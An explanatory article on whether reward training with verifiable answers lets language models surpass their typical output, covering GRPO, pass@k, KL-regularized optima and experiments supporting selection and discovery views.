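# Whether rewarding correct reasoning lifts a language model above its typical output

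## Imitation, reward and the measures of success

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing, which enables it to imitate both good and bad reasoning. In the second, it attempts problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or reward training for short.

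Reward training can raise scores steeply. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about whether such a rise means that the model now does reliably what it could previously do only sometimes, or that it can do something it could not do before.

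### What a perfect imitator produces

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that did come next becomes slightly more probable in that context. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, averaged over the data.

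Suppose a thousand texts share an opening, and 600 continue one way and 400 another. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns these continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it put all its probability on the majority continuation, the loss would be infinite, because the other 400 texts would have probability zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in the texts, and favors correct continuations only to the extent that they are common.

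The texts come from many people, and so, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out, the model learns to mimic a group and not a person. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what this implies for quality. Take k authors who answer the same questions in equal shares. A learner with unlimited data, free to fit any function, ends up with exactly the average of the authors' answer distributions. Now score each answer, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected score is a sum over possible answers of probability times score, which makes it linear in the probabilities. The score of the average is therefore the average of the scores:

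R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so an imitator that samples from what it learned cannot beat the best author.

Suppose three authors are right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If the imitator writes like each of them a third of the time, it is right (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 50% of the time, 40 points below the best author. With better data, where the best author wrote 80% of the corpus and the others 10% each, the imitator would be right 78% of the time. It would reach 90% only if the best author wrote the whole corpus.

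People write mostly about what they know, so it is a strong assumption that all authors answer the same questions. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer, each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's. Each scores 50% on a test that covers both fields equally, but a model that imitates the pair scores 90% if each writes only about their own field. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they show that it happens only if authors write more on the questions they answer better. The averaging argument still holds in a narrower form, because on any single question the imitator does no better than the author who is best at that question.

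The other way around the limit is to adjust the model's probabilities before sampling each token. The temperature setting does this by sharpening or flattening them. At temperature 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token. For example, a temperature of 0.6 turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three tokens into roughly 61%, 26% and 13%.

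With the three authors, the correct answer has half the probability. If the wrong half is spread over many different mistakes, the correct answer is the most likely one, and a temperature near 0 will produce it nearly every time, at least when the answer is one token long. This is how Zhang and colleagues obtained chess programs with higher ratings than any player whose games the programs had trained on. A low temperature fails when the weaker authors share a misconception, because their shared mistake can then be the most likely answer.

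### Four things "above typical" can mean

The lowest bar is the average of the data, which is 50% in the example. The average of the starting model's samples is close to this. The starting model is the model just before reward training, and it may be a base model, which is a plain text predictor, or a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. A model's typical output is the average of its samples, which can differ from the average of the data. Fine-tuning on good solutions raises it, and imperfect learning lowers it. The format of the answers also matters. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that base models with no worked examples in the prompt often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses, yet solved hard problems when sampled enough times.

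A more demanding standard is the best learned pattern the starting model samples. A learned pattern is a way of tackling a problem that already appears in the model's attempts with noticeable probability, like the manner of the 90% author. The best human work is usually the most demanding standard. The model may never sample some of that work, because it never absorbed it or because nobody wrote it down.

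DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9%, 62 points above the starting model's average. Taking a vote over several attempts at each problem raised its score to 86.7%, well above the average human entrant. Neither score measures whether the model went beyond the best pattern it had already learned, and the average entrant is far below the best human.

### One step of reward training

The reward comes from an automatic check. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the addition and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts that answer, compares it with the correct sum, 77, and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. The check usually ignores how the model reached its answer.

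Training then repeats a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many problems and adjusting the model towards the ones that passed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common rule for the adjustment, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.

Say the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These numbers are the attempts' advantages. The update then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. (Common versions also cap the size of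 a single update and penalize drift from an earlier copy of the model.)

This is a crude way to assign credit. It makes a mistake more likely to recur if the attempt still reached the correct answer, and a sound opening less likely if the attempt failed. The method relies on training over many groups, where steps that occur more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones become more likely overall.

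When all eight attempts fail, the mean and standard deviation are both 0, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the group produces no reward-driven update. The same happens when all eight attempts are correct, since there is no failure to move away from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update on a problem is proportional to this standard deviation, so it is greatest when half of the attempts succeed.

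Groups of attempts are often unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, that probability is 92%. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the same problem yields at least one success 47% of the time. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

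So reward can strengthen a solution only after the model has produced it by chance. But all problems share one set of parameters, so an update from one problem changes the model's chances on others, including problems it has never solved. Much of the dispute is about how much the model can improve on those unsolved problems this way.

### Counting successes

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over problems. Its companion is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, again averaged over problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves

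1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training lowered the chance per attempt to 0.01%, pass@256 would fall to 2.5%, as Chen Yang (2026) calculates in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, while pass@1 would fall by less than one percentage point.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, to measure coverage. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts per problem, the first model's coverage rises above 99% while the second's stays at 50%.

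Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) established what is now the standard method, which is to draw n attempts per problem (200 in the paper), count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of the n attempts includes at least one correct one. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average.

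Pass@k needs careful interpretation when k is large. It counts a success even if a user without an answer key might never find it among the failures. In mathematics, a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right number, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. A model with a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, so "never solved in 256 attempts" does not mean that the model could not produce the solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would spell out a proof given enough attempts, so any claim about what a model cannot do applies only to some number of attempts.

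The best sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which lowers the accuracy of each one but raises the chance that at least one of many succeeds.

Many current models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer, trying approaches and checking results. Developers reinforce this habit with reward training or copy it from another model's output. The passages can run to tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per attempt for most of its training and 65,536 after that.

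Every test limits how many tokens a response can use, and this limit is called the token budget. A response that reaches the limit is cut off without a final answer and counts as wrong, so the p in the formula is the chance of being right *within the budget*. Chen Yang found that, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a small thinking model ran out of room in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, a version of the same model with further reward training. At 32,000 tokens the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. Some of the apparent gap in ability at the tighter limit therefore came from DeepScaleR's shorter responses.

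### Three views of the gain

Reward training clearly makes a model's output more uniform, though researchers disagree about what else it changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of 15.6 distinct openings among 16 responses to AIME problems for the base model and 3.2 for the reward-trained one.

Yue and colleagues put forward the selection view, that reward training makes a model use its successful learned patterns more often but adds no new ones. The discovery view is that reward can lead to solutions the starting model never samples. *DeepSeek-R1* stated this view early on, arguing that copying people caps a model at their level. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) sets out the behavioral view, that most of the gain comes from finishing within the token budget and making fewer mistakes on problems the model could already solve.

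These views overlap, since a model that errs less often on familiar problems is also, in a sense, selecting, but they lead to different expectations. If changing only how the model samples, without marking its answers, recovers most of the gain, then discovery can explain little of it. The same is true if the starting model overtakes the reward-trained one when both have many attempts and enough tokens, as Yue and colleagues reported. Showing discovery requires problems that the starting model cannot solve in a very large number of attempts but that it solves after training. Problems that require new combinations of skills it already has are a natural place to look. It is also unclear whether the reasoning improves along with the answers, whether a trained model becomes right every time or just more often, and what kinds of error remain.

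## The selection view: reward favours the most successful learned patterns

The selection view rests on the fact that the model writes every training attempt itself, with no outside solutions. A starting model already solves many problems some of the time, so pass@1 can rise steeply just because the model shifts toward the kinds of attempt that work. On this view, the gains should stop at the best attempts the model already samples.

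### The ideal result of reward training

Developers often penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explained what this penalty does in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They wrote about rewards that reflect human preferences, but the mathematics also applies to right-or-wrong rewards. Without a penalty, if one text earns the highest reward, the best policy is to produce that text every time, which they call distribution collapse. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct attempts earn the same top reward, and nothing in the objective favours keeping more than one of them.

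The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given problem, let P₀(y) be the starting model's probability of producing attempt y, P(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

average of r(y) − β × average of log(P(y) / P₀(y))

where both averages are over the trained model's attempts. The second average is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as the trained model favors attempts that the starting model rarely made. The number β sets the price of moving away.

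Since r equals β × log e^(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β × average of log( P(y) / (P₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantities P₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1 over all attempts. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

P*(y) = P₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from P*. Z does not depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match, so the best P is P*. *RL with KL penalties* gives this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it compactly.

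Ideal training thus multiplies each attempt's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, every correct attempt gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every wrong attempt gets a factor of 1. If the starting model is right with probability p, training multiplies its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

For p = 0.10, the odds are 1 to 9. Setting β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, which raises p to 0.45. Setting β = 0.2 multiplies them by e⁵, about 148, which raises p to 0.94.

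| Starting chance of success | After ideal training, β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is central to the selection view, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Korbak and colleagues describe the starting model as a prior belief that the reward updates as evidence would, and no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

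The formula also preserves the relative frequencies of correct attempts. If the starting model reaches the right answer by algebra three times as often as by geometry, so does the ideal trained model. As β approaches zero, P* becomes the starting model's distribution with the wrong attempts removed. Anyone with an answer key could produce the same outputs without training, by sampling from the starting model until an attempt was correct.

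GRPO uses advantages in place of raw rewards, which favours correct attempts more strongly. Mroueh (2025) derived the corresponding formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong attempt is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2, compared with 1 for raw rewards. For p = 0.10 and β = 0.5, one ideal round of GRPO lifts the success rate to 99%, while raw rewards lift it to 45%. Mroueh proved that if the starting success rate is above zero, repeated rounds settle at a higher rate.

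### Sorting attempts by pattern

The formula treats each attempt separately, but people usually think of reasoning in terms of methods. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) therefore classifies models' attempts by method and compares how often each method appears before and after reward training.

One of their tasks was an easy version of Countdown, in which the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target, such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. One pattern was to start with the largest numbers and adjust with smaller ones, and another was to look for a pair that makes the target. A second task was to work out long sums with nested parentheses, and the researchers defined its patterns by the number of lines of working. For hard mathematics, they wrote 32 variants of each of two competition problems, one about sharing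 coins among bags and one about the possible third sides of a triangle. On Countdown and the mathematics problems, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, read a sample of attempts, described the patterns in them and sorted the remaining attempts by pattern.

In every task, training moved the model toward patterns with higher success rates. On Countdown, the model relied mainly on three patterns before training. After training, it mostly used the most accurate pattern and used the fourth most accurate much less. On the long sums, attempts converged on the most accurate pattern, which was to use only one or two lines. On the triangle problem, only the most accurate pattern became much more common.

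The researchers then tested whether the model had also become better at carrying out each pattern. They took the opening of a starting-model attempt that followed a given pattern, added it to the prompt, and had the models from before and after training finish the solution. Success rates often barely differed between the two, most clearly on Countdown. This is good evidence for selection, but because the starting model wrote the openings for both, the test could not detect any improvement in how the trained model begins. Chen, Li and Zou also caution that the automatic sorting needs further validation.

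A revised version of their study, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, adds that training mainly alters a small set of critical tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, tested the importance of such tokens by swapping them between models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the starting model's responses reproduced the trained model's gains, and replacing a few of the trained model's choices with the starting model's removed them. Training may therefore change which path the model takes at a few points, but the results fit equally well with the model simply making fewer mistakes there.

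### From the average to the maximum

To explain their results, Chen, Li and Zou modeled reasoning in two steps. Given a question, the model picks a pattern, and the pattern then leads to a correct answer at a fixed rate. Training changes only how often the model picks each pattern. Under this assumption, the ideal result is

new share of a pattern ∝ old share × e^(success rate / β)

Suppose the three authors who are right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time represent three equally common patterns of reasoning. The starting model, trained by imitation, matches their average accuracy of 50%. At β = 0.2, ideal reward training changes the patterns' shares to about 87%, 12% and 2%, which raises accuracy to 84%. As β approaches zero, the first pattern's share approaches 100% and the model's accuracy approaches 90%, the highest of the three.

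This is the clearest statement of the selection view, but it limits accuracy to the success rate of the best pattern because it assumes that success rates are fixed. If training could favour individual correct attempts, as in the general formula, accuracy in the same example would reach 99% at β = 0.2. Exceeding the limit therefore depends on whether a model can learn to avoid the 10% of cases in which its best pattern fails.

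Even if the success rates are fixed, the best pattern may take a long time to win. Models turn scores into probabilities, and without a penalty each pattern's score changes at a rate of

share of the pattern × (its success rate − the model's current accuracy)

A pattern's share grows if its success rate is above the model's current average, and the shares of common patterns change faster than those of rare ones. Chen, Li and Zou distinguish a fast and a slow regime. Training is fast when the model's accuracy is already higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best, because then only the best pattern's share grows. The time needed to reduce all the others to a combined share of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε.

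Training is slow when the second-best pattern also succeeds more often than average. Suppose the best pattern succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 5% of attempts, the second-best succeeds 60% of the time and makes up 70%, and the remaining 25% of attempts succeed 10% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 49%. The best pattern's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.49), or about 0.02, and the second-best's at 0.70 × (0.60 − 0.49), or about 0.08. The second-best pattern's lead therefore grows at first, and its score starts to fall only once overall accuracy passes 60%. Chen, Li and Zou's bound on this delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer relative to the others.

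A training run of ordinary length can therefore end on a good pattern that is not the best one. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar result for models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on known mixtures of data. Reward training amplified one format from the mixture and suppressed the others, and that format was not always the one that performed best.

One remedy is to fine-tune first on examples that use the best pattern, which makes it common enough for the fast regime. Another, proposed in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), is to add different suffixes to each problem to prompt different patterns, measure which succeeds most often, and train on the responses that used it.

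### Can a pattern itself improve?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested the assumption of fixed success rates by controlling which strategies a model had learned. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with shuffled symbols so that the model could not rely on sums it already knew. In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number, which suits forward reasoning (taking the operations in order). In inversion problems, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which suits backward reasoning (undoing the operations from last to first).

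The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems of two to five steps, one using only forward solutions, one using only backward solutions, and one using a random mix. They then gave each copy reward training on problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy on these longer problems changed as follows.

| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
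|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Much of this supports the selection view. Within about 40 training steps, the model that could use both strategies learned to match each type of problem with the strategy that suited it. Models that could use only one strategy made no progress on the type of problem that strategy did not suit, and the researchers saw no new strategy emerge in any run.

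The backward-only model is the exception. It had no other strategy to select, yet reward training raised its accuracy on inversion problems from 39% to 96%. This happened only when the reward-training problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning data. Reward training on problems of two to five steps lowered accuracy to 26%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that selection and execution contributed similar amounts to the improvement in their experiments, although they call selection the largest source. A model that always picked the right strategy but carried it out only as well as the single-strategy models did before reward training would score about 70% overall. The model with both strategies went from 47% to 96%, so better choices account for roughly 23 points and better execution for roughly 26.

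Whether a gain counts as selection or improvement also depends on how finely one divides the patterns. The model improved at "backward reasoning" if that is one pattern, but the same change counts as selection if "backward reasoning without a slip in step seven" is a separate pattern. With fine enough patterns, selection can describe any gain on a problem that the starting model sometimes solved. To test the claim that training only selects, researchers must therefore define the patterns in advance, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did.

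### How a rare pattern takes over

Selection can look like a new ability if the successful pattern was rare at first. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed this with parity, a task that is very hard to do in one step but easy in small steps. The input is a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Changing any one number flips the answer, so a model that looks at only part of the string can do no better than guess.

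The training data mixed two kinds of demonstration. Short ones gave only the answer, and long ones also showed the running product after each number. When the strings had 50 numbers and 25% of the demonstrations were long, the models quickly learned to carry out the long method but learned nothing useful from the short demonstrations, even after millions of examples. At temperature 1, a quarter of their responses were long and correct, matching the training mixture. The rest were short guesses that were right half the time, for a total accuracy of 62.5%.

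When the models always chose the most likely token, accuracy was only 50%, no better than chance. A long response starts with the first number of the string, while a short response is a guess that equals that number half of the time. Suppose a share q of the training responses are long. Among the responses that start with the first number, the long ones, which continue, have weight q, and the short ones, which stop there, have weight (1 − q)/2. Stopping is more likely whenever q is below 1/3, so the model only guesses. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model worse here, because the long responses are in the minority.

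Reward training makes long responses more common than short ones. In STaR, the simplest of the three algorithms tested, the model trains on its own correct attempts. Out of 100 initial attempts, 25 are long and all of them are correct, while 75 are short and about 37.5 are correct. Long responses therefore make up 25 of the 62.5 correct attempts, or 40%. Each round doubles the odds of a long response because half of the short ones are wrong, so a second round raises the share to 57%. Once the share passes 1/3, a model that always picks the most likely token writes out the whole calculation and gets every answer right.

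Doubling makes the process fast even when long demonstrations are scarce. A starting share of 1% passes the threshold in six rounds, and a share of 0.1% in nine. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified model trained first by prediction and then by reward learns parity efficiently unless the share of long demonstrations is exponentially small in the length of the string.

The same pattern appeared in multiplication of five-digit numbers. With worked solutions in 25% of the data, the accuracy of the most likely response rose from near 0 after prediction training to close to 100% after reward training. A benchmark that records only the most likely response would appear to show a new ability, although the model was already producing correct worked solutions in a minority of its samples before reward training. In the hardest version, with seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in 10%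 of the data, the models never learned the long method from the demonstrations, so reward training had nothing to amplify.

The result was less clear with a pretrained model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept the written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Reward training quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a copy fine-tuned with the reasoning in every example. The model then surpassed that copy, with responses that no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers think it was probably drawing on its original training data, which would still be selection, but they could not confirm this because they did not control that data.

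### What the algorithms maximize

Real training covers many problems at once, and algorithms differ in how much weight they give to each. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what common algorithms maximize as a function of p, the chance of solving a problem. REINFORCE, the basic method, maximizes the average of p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its correct attempts, comes close to maximizing the average of log p, and GRPO comes close to maximizing the average of 2 arcsin √p.

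All three functions increase with p. On a single problem they share the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on correct answers. They differ in slope, which is how much the objective gains from a small rise in p:

| Chance of success p | REINFORCE (slope 1) | GRPO (slope 1/√(p(1 − p))) | Log p (slope 1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
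| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives the same weight to a problem the model almost always solves as to one it almost never solves. These weights apply to changes in p, the model's success rate on a problem. When successes are rare, an update of a given size barely changes p, so GRPO's update is still strongest at p = 50%, as Bay and Yearick found.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called MaxRL that moves toward the log p objective and so toward hard problems. Its starting point is the series

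log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximizing log p therefore means maximizing the sum of pass@k over every k, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reward training keeps only the k = 1 term, pass@1. MaxRL includes more terms as the number of attempts per problem grows.

MaxRL differs from GRPO by one line of code, which divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the single failure gets −3.9 under GRPO and −1 under MaxRL.

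On a maze task, MaxRL with 16 attempts per problem beat GRPO with 128. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested each on four sets of mathematics problems. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL achieved higher pass@k than the starting model, whereas GRPO lost coverage at large k. Some of the narrowing that people attribute to reward training in general therefore comes from the choice of objective. MaxRL still makes no update when every attempt at a problem fails.

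### Why the formula does not prove a ceiling

The row of zeros in the first table describes a case that almost never occurs. A language model computes its token probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. The result is always positive, so every possible response has some probability, however small, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

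Chen, Li and Zou give 0.001 as a typical β, which makes the multiplier e^(1/β) about 10^434. That would raise a starting chance of one in 10^100 to near-certainty. Taken literally, the formula predicts almost perfect scores on every problem that has a correct answer, but real training falls far short of this.

Sampling limits training because, as Davis and Recht point out, no algorithm of this kind can make progress without correct answers to learn from. If the model's chance of sampling a correct answer stays at one in a million, it is effectively zero for any realistic amount of training.

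It may not stay that small, because the formula optimizes each problem separately. Mroueh's derivation, for example, assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, so its behavior on one problem doesn't constrain its behavior on another. That assumption fails because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. *Echo Chamber* found that reward training on GSM8K also improved results on MATH, a harder set of problems, and to a lesser extent on AIME problems.

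If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, a group of 64 attempts will contain a success about 6% of the time, and reward can start to act on the hard problem directly. But practice on easier problems can also make a rare solution rarer.

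## The discovery view: reward can produce solutions the starting model never samples

Supporters of the discovery view accept that reward can only strengthen what the model samples, but point out that training also changes what it samples. Their evidence comes from problems that the starting model never solves in a large number of attempts.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of whether reward produces new solutions, because the model's training text may include similar problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore used a programming language they had made up.

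### An invented programming language

Manufactoria is a browser game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colors. One kind of machine removes the first color and sends the robot along a path that depends on that color. Another adds a color to the end of the tape. Sun and colleagues turned the game's diagrams into a small text language and wrote new puzzles for it. Solutions to the original game existed only as images, so no model could have learned the language beforehand.

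The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS. In each one, the model must write a program that makes a factory accept a robot if the robot's tape contains a particular run of colors, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject it otherwise. The starting model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and never wrote a fully working program. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts puts its average chance of success below roughly 0.02%.

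The researchers then trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles. They first used a pass-or-fail reward, given only to programs that passed every test case. Every attempt failed, so the model made no progress.

Next, each program's reward was the share of test cases it passed. This let the model improve at first, but the gains stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One possible reason is that partial credit also rewards approaches that don't lead to a full solution. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct.

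The researchers succeeded by first training the model with credit for each test case passed, then switching to pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for the way some small networks memorize their training examples and only much later, suddenly, generalize. The jump could happen without a sudden insight, though. Each training step used 48 puzzles, with a group of 16 attempts at each. When 0.1% of attempts succeed, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. When 10% succeed, 81% of groups contain a success. Each improvement speeds up the next, and this alone would produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

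The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another developer and with a second family of Manufactoria puzzles, though performance on those puzzles collapsed later in training. The researchers used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting point.

The warm-up worked only where earning partial credit moved the model toward a full solution. In a harder family, PREPEND, the factory must put colors at the front of the tape, although its machines can only add them at the end. Credit per test case rose a little and then leveled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

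Practice on certain other puzzles could replace the warm-up. The researchers trained the model on three basic families of puzzles, then on an intermediate family, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate puzzles involved checking whether a tape matched a pattern, but not when they involved reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with another number, even though the two intermediate families were about equally hard.

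### What carried over to new problems

The researchers tested transfer in a separate experiment called BouncingSim. The same starting model had to write programs that predict the positions of objects bouncing inside polygons. Some problems have a container that rotates or moves, and others have gravity or more than one object. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the researchers used pass-or-fail reward from the beginning. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. After 300 steps, the researchers tested the model on several kinds of new problem.

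| Test problems | Fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Special setups with perfectly periodic motion | Near 0% |

The combinations are the most encouraging result, since the starting model almost never solved them (a later section covers how models combine skills). Sun and colleagues think code makes this easier, because a program can often handle two effects by merging the parts that handle each one. The periodic cases require a different idea, noticing that the motion repeats, and the model did not learn this in training.

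These results concern a skill the starting model already had in a weak form, so they do not show how far the method it learned from scratch in Manufactoria would generalize.

### A gap that remained after 256 attempts

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a larger model and a more practical task. They trained models to turn the description of a programming problem into a formal specification, which defines the correct outputs without explaining how to compute them. For sorting, a specification might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. The models wrote these specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements and proofs.

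The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, about two-thirds of which came from a pipeline of other models. This raised pass@1 on specifications from 4.5% to 18.7%. Reward training on 8,579 further problems then raised it to 65.7%.

Researchers gave the fine-tuned model and the reward-trained model up to 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems to find out whether reward training had only made solutions the model could already produce more likely.

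| Solved within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only by the reward-trained model | 33 |
| Only by its starting model | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

With 256 attempts per problem, the reward-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. With eight attempts, the reward-trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model did with 256.

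The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the reward-trained model had few problems left to solve. The starting model gained 2.7 points from the last doubling of attempts. At that pace it would need about 4,000 attempts to reach 96.3%, but its gains were shrinking with each doubling. If there is a crossover (a later section covers these tests), it lies far beyond 256 attempts.

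The starting model in this comparison had already been fine-tuned, which can damage a model. Fine-tuning cut the 27B model's score on the 2025 AIME from 84.1% to 31.0%. Reward training then raised it to 69.3%, although the training contained only specification and coding tasks. It seems to have restored abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, which may explain why some of the 33 problems became solvable. This is unlikely to explain all of them, because the original model, before fine-tuning, solved only 14.3% of the test problems in four attempts.

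The starting model might also have solved more problems with a higher temperature and no cutoff on unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cutoff of 0.95. The cutoff restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so some responses have zero probability.

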